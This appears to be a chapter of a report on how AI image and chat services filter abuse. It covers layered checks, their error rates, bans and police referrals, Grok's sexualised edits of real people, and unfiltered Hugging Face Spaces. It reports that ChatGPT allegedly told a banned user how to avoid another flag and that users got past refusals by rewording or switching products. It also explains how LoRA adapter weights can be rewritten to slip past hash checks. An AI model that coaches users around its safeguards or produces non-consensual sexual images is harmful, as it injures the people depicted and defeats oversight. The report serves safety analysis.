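| Account action | The account's history | A wrongly banned user loses the whole service |

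The first four steps happen while the user waits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how they work in ChatGPT's image generator. Classifiers refuse some requests before they reach the generator. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture. If it finds a violation at either point, the user gets no picture.

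Uploads need two kinds of check for CSAM. OpenAI compares them with hashes of known abuse images and also runs a classifier from Thorn, which can flag images not yet recorded. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*, fewer than five such classifiers are on sale. Thorn's and Google's account for the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms have disclosed using. An image that gets past one service's upload check may therefore get past many others that use the same classifier.

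OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers a newer version of the generator, which also checks for malicious edits by analysing the uploaded picture together with the instruction. This can help against NCII because the same instruction can be harmless for one photograph and abusive for another.

The model can refuse a request based on the whole conversation, whereas a prompt classifier may receive only the latest message. If the user mentioned ten messages ago that the picture shows a colleague, the model can take that into account. The output classifier checks the generated picture, but only after the company has paid for it and the user has waited for it.

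Some services check only prompts or only responses unless the deployer adds another check. The adjustable filters that Google Cloud offers with its Gemini models examine only responses. A deployer who wants to check prompts as well can buy a separate screening service or send each prompt to a second, smaller Gemini model. Google lists extra cost and delay as drawbacks of both. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that checks that use a language model typically take five to ten times as long as ordinary classifiers.

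Checks also work better when they pass on what they find. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system for small text models in which one stage looks up documents and the last stage compares the model's answer with them before releasing it. When they stopped passing the documents to the last stage but left the checks unchanged, the accuracy of its release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. An output classifier for edited photographs might also gain from receiving the original photograph, but their experiment did not involve pictures.

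### What two checks catch in an image generator

The Images 2.0 card gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, ran them through the model, and recorded which of the resulting images each check would have stopped. Another model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

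| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the image check was more valuable than the prompt check. Without the image check, another 129 forbidden pictures would have got through, compared with 60 without the prompt check. But the prompt check saves computing, because it would have stopped 529 of the pictures before the generator ran.

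The two checks mostly miss different pictures. In standard mode, about 20 of the 685 pictures would have got past both checks if their misses were independent, and 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number 58. The AI judges in Yang's test of agent actions shared far more of their misses. One likely reason is that those judges all read the same text, while here one check examines words and the other examines a picture.

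Someone who typed these prompts would have received a forbidden picture 0.9% of the time in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, even though thinking mode looks worse in the last row of the table. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so it generated far fewer forbidden ones, and those that remained were presumably subtler. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on the model it is attached to, and can fall when that model becomes safer.

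OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of outputs in standard mode were safe. That figure includes the 78% of pictures that broke no rule even before filtering, so the 96.1% in the table is a better measure of the filters.

The card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, does not report results for each layer separately. The two models it covers showed a forbidden picture in response to 1.09% and 1.41% of the test prompts, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither model's difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The card for Images 2.0 had put that model's rate at 0.9%, and the two figures for it presumably differ because OpenAI used a different test. Comparing results from different cards therefore doesn't show whether a generator has become safer, even when the same company publishes them.

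The later card does break the results down by type of content. For prompts about hate, the stronger of the two new models produced a harmless picture 87.7% of the time, and the filters blocked 11.9%. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4% and 89.1%. Protection against sexual pictures therefore depends almost entirely on the filters, which people can remove from a downloaded model.

The remaining 0.52% of sexual prompts led to a forbidden picture, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one forbidden picture from the newer model and four from the older one. The sexual category covers all sexual content, so neither figure is specific to NCII. The card puts compromising pictures of real people in a different category, which also includes religious satire.

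### The price in wrongful blocks

Neither card gives figures for how often the filters block permitted requests, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have let no forbidden pictures through in either test.

OpenAI (2025) measured both kinds of error in a March addendum on GPT-4o's image generator. It took thousands of conversations in which outside red teamers had tried to get forbidden pictures and reran them with different safeguards switched on.

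| Safeguards | Forbidden output avoided | Permitted request not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of prompts and outputs | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| The same, with refusals by the chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |

For every 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests like those in the test, the chat model's refusals would prevent 16 forbidden outputs and block 85 permitted requests. Ordinary users would probably be refused less often, because red teamers' permitted requests tend to be close to what the rules forbid. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. A company might accept it to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) but not to prevent a slightly gory film poster.

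Even a very low error rate affects many people in a widely used service. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, users create more than 3 billion images a week with its generators. If filters wrongly blocked one request for every thousand of those images, that would be more than 3 million requests a week.

Kuamr and colleagues give the trade-off a formal statement, with four quantities for any guardrail (their word for a filter around a model):

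- Missed harm is P(pass | harmful), the probability that a harmful output passes the check.
- Lost usefulness is E[*U*(*y*) − *U*(*y*′)], where *y* is the model's original answer, *y*′ is the answer after filtering, and *U* scores how useful an answer is.
- Wrongful blocking is P(block | harmless), the probability that the check rejects a harmless output.
- Delay is E[Δ*t*], the average time the check adds.

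Researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they compared, proposed a "no free lunch" hypothesis that any attempt to reduce missed harm must make at least one of the other three worse. They tested this by running commercial filters, smaller classifiers and language models acting as judges on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as medical questions. They report that the results support the hypothesis.

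The hypothesis holds for a single classifier with an adjustable cut-off. Suppose a classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.8 might catch 80 of 100 forbidden pictures and block 10 of 10,000 harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 might catch 95 forbidden pictures but block 200 harmless ones. Changing the cut-off can't improve both numbers, but a better classifier can, so the hypothesis is less convincing as a claim about every possible improvement.

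Models' own refusals can also differ more in how much they limit usefulness than in how much harm they prevent. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sent 84 test cases to each of ten text models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few answers gave harmful help, and the models differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and how well they redirected people to something safe. The evidence is thin because automated judges scored fewer than half of the responses and no person checked them.

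### Cheaper filters for text

In 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, text filters designed to stop a model from helping users with weapons, especially chemical ones. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it, so the service can stop the answer partway through.

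In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took 23.7% more computing power.

The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, has two stages. The first screens all traffic with a check that takes very little computing power and uses signals from inside the model as it works. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs one-fortieth of the computing power of a large classifier that examines every exchange, according to Anthropic, but red teams still get past filters of this kind.

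Running a small check first saves compute because the large classifier then runs on only a few exchanges. Suppose the large classifier uses 10 units of compute per exchange, while the first check uses 0.1 units and sends 3% of traffic to the large classifier. The average is then 0.1 + 0.03 × 10, or 0.4 units per exchange, which is one twenty-fifth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything.

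This arrangement also changes how errors combine. In the image generator, either check can block a picture by itself, so wrongful blocks add up. A two-stage system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 3% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.03%. However, the large classifier in the second stage never examines anything the first stage lets through. The first stage therefore has to err towards flagging, which is acceptable because a false alarm there uses some computing but doesn't block the exchange by itself.

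The successor is hard to reconcile with the no free lunch hypothesis because it reduced both wrongful refusals and the computation needed. The results are less informative about image generators. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text, but whether an image is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on the consent of the person depicted.

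### From a flagged message to a closed account

The service needs a log to find patterns across requests, and the log is most useful if it records what the checks allowed as well as what they blocked. When a harmful picture reaches somebody, every check has allowed it, and the company needs to find out why. Zhou and colleagues' system records every decision, including decisions to allow something, with the rule behind it, the evidence and the outcome.

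OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process that begins with automated tools scanning what users write and upload, and how they behave over time. When a tool flags something, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier activity. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or send the case for closer investigation. OpenAI can then close all of a user's accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. For lesser violations, OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings and limits on sharing.

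Later review can use methods that would be too slow while a user waits. For pictures that might help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI has models with advanced knowledge of biology review conversations afterwards, alongside human reviewers. In some cases it suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse, but neither review nor suspension removes pictures the user has already saved.

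Even a complete log covers only one company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that people behind organised campaigns usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. One company may therefore see only a few requests from a harmful project, all of which look harmless. Someone who makes NCII could similarly find a person's photographs on one service, edit them on a second and post them on a third.

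A ban applies to an account, so the person behind it can open another and has good reason to pose as a new customer. The service can catch more banned users by asking everyone for more proof of identity, but it also collects more personal data from people who have done nothing wrong.

### Deciding when to call the police

Closing an account does not remove any danger the user poses to other people. A company that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can report the image itself. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. When a user may be planning a violent attack, the company has to judge the user's intent from a conversation.

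False positives are hard to avoid because so few users are planning violence. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be planning an attack. Many of the others would be novelists, students and frightened people.

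Eslamimehr argues that risky content is not proof of a person's intent. A service can refuse a doubtful request on weak evidence, because a mistaken refusal does little damage. But reporting someone to an outside body should require further evidence, a documented purpose and approval by a person with independent authority to give it. In SAGE, the architecture Eslamimehr proposes, no classifier can trigger such a report by itself.

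Under an earlier policy, OpenAI might contact police about an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Futurism reported that critics asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and what would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. A high threshold for referral reduces such mistakes but leaves more real threats unreported.

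### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told the police.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, and that the automated check flagged the posts. Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral, although the newspaper reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted one.

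In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold at the time. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because someone may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method or a date. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account under the new criteria. However, OpenAI wrote the letter after the attack, when the account's importance was obvious, and the letter doesn't show how many harmless users would be referred to the police under the same criteria.

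The ban also failed, because the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users did not catch. The company found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, direct contacts with Canadian police, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violent content.

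*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises the first report on what the two accounts contained, which the magazine *Mother Jones* published in September 2026. The user told ChatGPT that the first account had been banned. The chatbot reportedly explained why and gave advice on avoiding another flag. It refused some later requests, but the user got past the refusals by repeating or rewording the requests.

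If the report is accurate, the model's own answers helped defeat the checks around it. The conversation also contained direct evidence that a banned user had returned, so OpenAI could have found the second account from the text alone. OpenAI declined to answer the journalist's questions, including whether any system had flagged that account, so outsiders cannot tell whether the automated check missed it or a reviewer saw it and let it continue.

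Court cases may settle this. Families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting have sued OpenAI in California (Digital Journal, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and cites two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic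 tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

The company has also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of referrals by country or the error rates of its system for estimating users' ages.

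## One model offered through several products

A check on a hosted service covers only the products that the company connects it to. Companies often offer one model through an app, a website and a programming interface, so someone refused in one can try another. In early 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image editor on the social network X while people could still use it elsewhere. On the hosting site Hugging Face, many separate parties, rather than one company, build small products on the same servers, and hardly any of them add a check.

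### The wave of edits on X

Grok is a chatbot that can generate and edit images. X users can ask the Grok account to edit a picture, and the account posts the result in public. Grok is also available in its own app, on Grok.com and through a programming interface. X Corp. operates the social network and xAI develops the chatbot, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Both companies now belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

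In late December 2025, X users began flooding the Grok account with requests to undress people in real photographs, including children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated from data on X that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

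The Center also estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of all kinds between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 of children. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* explains that these 11 days run from the launch of photo editing to the day X restricted it. The estimate works out to about 11,000 images an hour on average. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes Canada's privacy commissioner, who cited researchers who found "well over 6,000" an hour at one point. The figures probably differ because researchers covered different periods and defined "sexualised" differently. That word is also broader than NCII, so not every image in the 3 million shows a real person who objected.

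### Which product each restriction covered

By 6 January, governments around the world were criticising Grok, according to the Associated Press report *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). Musk at first defended users' right to make whatever the law allowed. xAI changed the app's code only when several countries threatened bans, according to *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026).

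On 9 January X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. Those users could still use the feature to undress people in images, according to a Futurism timeline. The web version continued to produce graphic sexual images for free, including images of apparent children.

In mid-January X's safety team announced stricter limits on the Grok account on X. The account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and only paying users could make or edit any images through it. Reporters then used a free account in the Grok app and got pictures of a person in a bikini, according to a news report reposted by techyes. They ran the test soon after the announcement, so xAI may still have been rolling out changes. However, the announced restrictions named only the Grok account on X, so the result did not contradict them.

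| Product | Limit of 9 January | Block of mid-January | What journalists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Covered | Covered | April: dozens of sexualised images of real women on X |
| Grok app | Not named | Not named | January: revealing pictures on a free account |
| Grok.com | Not covered | Not named | January: free sexual images; June: dozens of images and videos of famous women |
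| Programming interface | Not named | Not named | Unclear |

The April finding comes from NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, which reviewed a month of posts. It doesn't show that the block on the Grok account had failed, because a user can make a picture in the app, save it and post it on X without the account's check ever examining it. However, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the block stopped the more obvious requests but that people could get around it by rewording them.

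SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed any step that reduced harm but objected that the protection came only after the abuse had occurred.

### What WIRED found on Grok's website

In June 2026 WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of well-known women, including a politician, who had not agreed to them. Some were animated or obviously artificial, and others looked like real photographs. Copies of some had appeared on X only days earlier. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* gives the fullest account outside WIRED.

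These links were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of abuse. Grok.com hides the dates of its images, which makes it hard to tell which ones users made after the January changes. It also keeps images private unless the user shares them, and nobody outside the company can count the private ones.

WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on other companies' chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them. Google's Gemini refused one but produced a picture for another.

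xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the images soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X removed the posts that linked to them. In April X's safety team had said that it prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people. There is evidence that the companies acted on this. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and far fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of forums about sexual deepfakes were complaining about the stricter filters, which also suggests that these had some effect.

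The companies told Canada's privacy commissioner that they had stopped users from altering clothing in photographs and had added checks to find abusive images on social networks. The commissioner concluded in June that they had not shown that these measures worked. He recommended suspending the tool until adequate safeguards were in place. A suspension would have covered every product at once. xAI agreed to some of his recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

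### Why the product under scrutiny gets fixed first

The Grok account on X replies in public, so journalists could count its images and regulators could see them. Nobody could make a similar count for the app or the website. A company responding to public criticism has more reason to fix the product its critics can see. xAI has not explained why it restricted the account on X first, but it may have done so to prevent the most harm, since a picture posted there immediately reaches strangers and often the person in it.

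Starting with public posts makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose people send an image editor 100,000 abusive requests, 60,000 through public posts and 40,000 through the app and website. The company adds a check to public posts that refuses 90% of the abusive requests made there, or 54,000, and lets 6,000 through. The app and website still fulfil all 40,000 of theirs. If half of the refused requests are then retried in the app, another 27,000 succeed.

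| | Before the check | Check on public posts only | Same check on all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images made through public posts | 60,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Abusive images made elsewhere | 40,000 | 67,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 73,000 | 10,000 |

In this invented example, researchers who counted only the images that the account posted would report a 90% fall, while the total fell by 27%. Nobody has published the share of Grok users who actually switched products, so the fall that researchers noticed on X may reflect a real reduction, a move to private use, or both. Counting all the images on X would be slightly more accurate, because it would include those that people made in the app and then posted.

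The last column assumes that a refused user can't get a different answer by changing products. Preventing this is the main advantage of putting the check on the servers that run the image model. If all four of Grok's products send their requests to those servers, the check would receive every photograph and instruction. xAI could still set different rules for different products, for example by allowing only paying adults to make sexual images of imaginary people. But a ban on sexual edits of real people would apply in all of them, including any product xAI launched later.

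A shared check would have closed the gap that reporters found in the Grok app in January, provided it could recognise the requests. It might not have stopped everything that WIRED found in June. Some of those videos showed famous women partly clothed and held captive by a giant, so a classifier trained to detect nudity could have let them through. Some users also described the scene without explicit words, so a prompt check alone could have missed their requests.

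xAI's own rules make the classifier's job harder. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in films for adult audiences. Companies that refuse all sexual images need to recognise only that an image is sexual. xAI also has to decide whether the person in it is real. An uploaded photograph is a strong clue, but a prompt that describes a celebrity comes with no photograph, so the check has to recognise the name, the description or the face.

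The check doesn't cover images made before the company installs it. Saved images on Grok.com don't pass through the generator again when someone opens a link, so xAI would also have to scan its stored images. A blind spot in the shared classifier would also affect every product. A company therefore has reason to keep some checks in each product too, particularly where the product has information the server lacks, such as whether a picture will appear in public.

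Text models also reach people through many products. The counts for Grok concern pictures, so they do not measure how often people switch products to get forbidden text.

### Spaces on Hugging Face

A Space is a small web app on Hugging Face that lets visitors use a model in their browser, usually for free and without installing anything. A Space might restore old photographs, for example. The builder writes the code and chooses the model, which often comes from another developer, and Hugging Face provides the servers. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models.

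A filter in a Space's code would be an enforcement point, because visitors cannot change the code. Hugging Face's content policy also prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined what happens in practice. It was a three-part study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, and each part used a different sample.

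| Part | Sample | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video | A language model, GLM-5.2 | 3% checked outputs; none checked inputs |
| Model test | Nine models behind highly ranked image-editing Spaces | The researchers | Seven undressed the person in a test picture |
| Request log | 1,081 requests received in one week | A vision-language model, Gemma 4, with some manual checks | 73% were sexual |

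For the code audit, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then used GLM-5.2 to look for checks in the source code of those that produced images or video. The 3% with an output check amounts to about 15 Spaces. Most of these used the classifier that comes with Stable Diffusion, which does not detect whether a sexual image shows a real person.

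The audit may have missed some checks. If a Space sends requests to another company's servers, that company may filter them, and its filter would not appear in the Space's code. GLM-5.2 could also have misread some programs, and the study gives no error rate for it. Auditing popular Spaces makes sense because many people use them, but the result may not apply to all 1.5 million.

Missing checks would matter less if the models themselves could not undress people, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking for image editing. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and the same short, undisguised request to undress the person. Seven of the nine did so. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

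Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for all image editors. The researchers describe prompting the models that power the Spaces, although news reports often say that they tested nine Spaces. A Space could in principle have blocked its model's output, but the code audit suggests that few would.

### A week of requests

The researchers also wanted to know what people ask such tools to do. No collection of real requests existed, so they put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and recorded what visitors submitted. The Spaces never generated an image and showed every visitor an error message. The researchers did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they stored no account names or internet addresses.

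Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests to the Spaces, in 33 languages. About 790 were sexual. Of those, 83% (roughly 655, or about 61% of the 1,081) asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of these people were women. Most of the non-sexual requests were for ordinary edits such as removing a background.

Gemma 4 classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, as concerning a minor. That is 4.9% of all requests, though a later note from AI Forensics gives a figure of up to 4.5%. The researchers checked some of Gemma's classifications by hand but do not report its accuracy. Judging age from a picture is difficult, so the figure for minors is less certain than the share of requests that were sexual.

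Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for the explicit use of such Spaces, because some other Spaces openly advertise sexual content. The experiment doesn't establish that it is a lower bound. Visitors presumably believed that the tool worked, but each got an error message, and anyone who reworded a failed request would be counted again, since removing duplicates doesn't remove rewordings. Without account data, the researchers could not tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

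The 73% figure also doesn't measure the share for image editors in general. Mainstream products refuse these requests, so the people who make them have a reason to use tools that don't. Abusive requests can therefore be a large share of the requests to an unfiltered tool even if they are rare across all image editors.

Only 3.6% of the requests in AI Forensics' sample involved someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. WIRED's search of Grok.com had found famous women, but a search of public links is much more likely to turn up people the searcher can recognise. A filter with a list of celebrity names might therefore reduce embarrassing news stories while leaving almost everyone in the sample unprotected.

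### Leaving the check to somebody else

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Both statements appear in a letter to its chief executive from Margaret Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She asked what role the company, the operator of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service provider each have in preventing misuse. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner had referred the findings to the authorities.

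Hassan's question is hard to answer because each party can reasonably expect another to do the checking. The model's developer doesn't run the Space and may not know it exists. The person who built the Space may have meant it as a demonstration and may assume the platform handles abuse. Hugging Face runs the servers but didn't write the code, and it may expect the builder to know what the tool needs. One group of companies controlled all the Grok products and could have added the missing checks itself, whereas a check can be missing from a Space without anyone deciding to omit it.

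The platform's rules also put much of the work on its users. After warnings from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that people misuse their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company must enforce these terms once it becomes aware of a breach, whether from users' reports or its own safety work, but this duty alone doesn't determine which Spaces it should inspect.

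Users' reports will miss much of this misuse, since even the person in a picture may never learn which Space produced it. In 2025 journalists asked Hugging Face about sexual deepfake models, and its head of communications told them to report any they knew of. The company removed some after the journalists sent it the addresses, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. xAI likewise removed the images that WIRED had found.

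Transformer also quotes an article by Hugging Face executives which said that, for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Many parties contribute to the problem, but a specific party has to install any check on a Space, and assigning responsibility to society doesn't establish which party that is.

### Testing Spaces from the outside

Hugging Face's technical point is reasonable because a Space can contain almost any program, so a platform-wide filter would have to work out which data passing through each Space was a prompt or a picture. But the company could test whether a Space will undress people in pictures without reading visitors' requests.

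*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) describes a system that does this. Most of the popular Spaces are built with Gradio, an open-source toolkit for making demos, so another program can send them requests automatically. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face listed as trending, 83% used Gradio.

The output of such a test needs two checks. A program compares the face in the original picture with the face in the result, and a classifier examines the result for sexual content. The test treats the result as possible NCII if:

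*F*(input, output) ≥ *a* and *S*(output) ≥ *b*

Here *F* measures how similar the two faces are, *S* is the score for sexual content, and *a* and *b* are cut-offs the operator chooses. A picture of the same person in a winter coat passes because *S* is low, as does a nude picture of someone with a completely different face, because *F* is low. If *a* is too high, the check misses results in which the model has altered the face slightly, and if it is too low, the check flags pictures of other people.

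Free programs exist for both measurements. Bouchaud and Faddoul found several Spaces that could undress people, but they did not publish how many such Spaces the system missed or how often it wrongly flagged others. Their work therefore shows that most of the popular Spaces can be tested automatically, but not how accurate the tests would be.

They also acknowledge that the check has gaps. Some visitors to their Spaces had asked for sexual poses with the clothes left on, which a nudity detector might not flag. If someone generates a picture of a celebrity without uploading a photograph, the program has no original face to compare, so it would need a separate way to recognise famous people.

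Hugging Face could use such a test to decide which Spaces need a closer look. A Space that fails may still be useful for restoring photographs, so the company could keep it online provided its builder adds a filter. The filter could apply the same two measurements to each visitor's picture and result. In the week of logged requests, it would have been relevant to the roughly 655 that asked for a sexualised version of somebody in the uploaded picture, and it should not have affected requests to remove a background.

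The face comparison avoids the need to block every sexual image, but like other filters it cannot detect consent. It would also flag an edit of an AI-generated person, since the program compares faces without determining whether either belongs to a real person.

The 17% of trending Spaces that don't use Gradio would need another kind of test or a human reviewer. If Hugging Face tested only the Gradio Spaces, people looking for an unfiltered tool could move to the others, much as Grok's users could move from X to the app. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever a builder updates a Space.

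## User-made adapters, chatbots and agent skills

User-made assets are things that users build and share on a platform. They include Hugging Face's Spaces, adapters for image generators, chatbots with a chosen personality, and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent follows to do a task. A single upload can produce pictures, conversations or actions for thousands of people, often on computers that the platform cannot monitor.

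### One check, many outputs

A company that runs an image generator can check every picture the generator makes. A site that hosts adapters for download can check each file at upload and for as long as it stays on the site, but it never receives the pictures that people make with their copies.

This matters even if the two kinds of check are equally accurate. Suppose there are 100 adapters, each reproducing a different person's face, and people try to make 1,000 sexual pictures with each one. An output check that misses 10% lets through 100 pictures of every person. An upload check that misses 10% stops 90 of the adapters, but people can make all 1,000 pictures with each of the other ten. Both checks let through 10,000 pictures in total, but the upload check leaves ten people with no protection.

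The output check also keeps informing the host about adapters already in use. The host can easily identify and remove an adapter that has caused 900 blocked pictures. If the host checks adapters only at upload, one that passes may draw no further attention unless somebody complains.

People can also combine an asset with others in ways that can't be seen from its own file. For example, someone can load an adapter trained on ordinary portraits of an actress into a generator made for pornography. Most of the adapters described in Transformer's July 2025 article about Hugging Face had file names or descriptions that marked them for use with such generators.

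### How an adapter changes a model

An image generator stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix *W* alone and trains two much smaller ones, *B* and *A*. When the model runs, it uses:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

Here *s* is the strength of the adapter, which the user can turn up or down. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. *B* might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so together they hold only 16,000. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the adapter can adjust every entry in *W*, although only in certain patterns. The adapter file contains pairs like this for many of the model's matrices.

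Adapters have so few numbers to train that making one takes little data, time or computing power. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found adapters of real people made from as few as 20 pictures. According to one tutorial, an adapter could be made in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home machines have.

An adapter file contains only numbers, so a moderator who opens it has no pictures or sentences to review, and the numbers' effect depends on the model they modify. Two files can also contain different numbers and do the same thing. If *B* were the single number 6 and *A* the number 2, their product would be 12, and replacing them with 3 and 4 would leave the product the same. Full matrices can be rewritten in endless ways without changing their product, and each rewrite gives a file with a different hash that produces the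 same pictures. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, a disguise of this general type made the weight-reading classifier less accurate.

Hosts can run an adapter to find out what it does, but that takes computing power. They often rely instead on the title, tags, description and example pictures that the uploader provides.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

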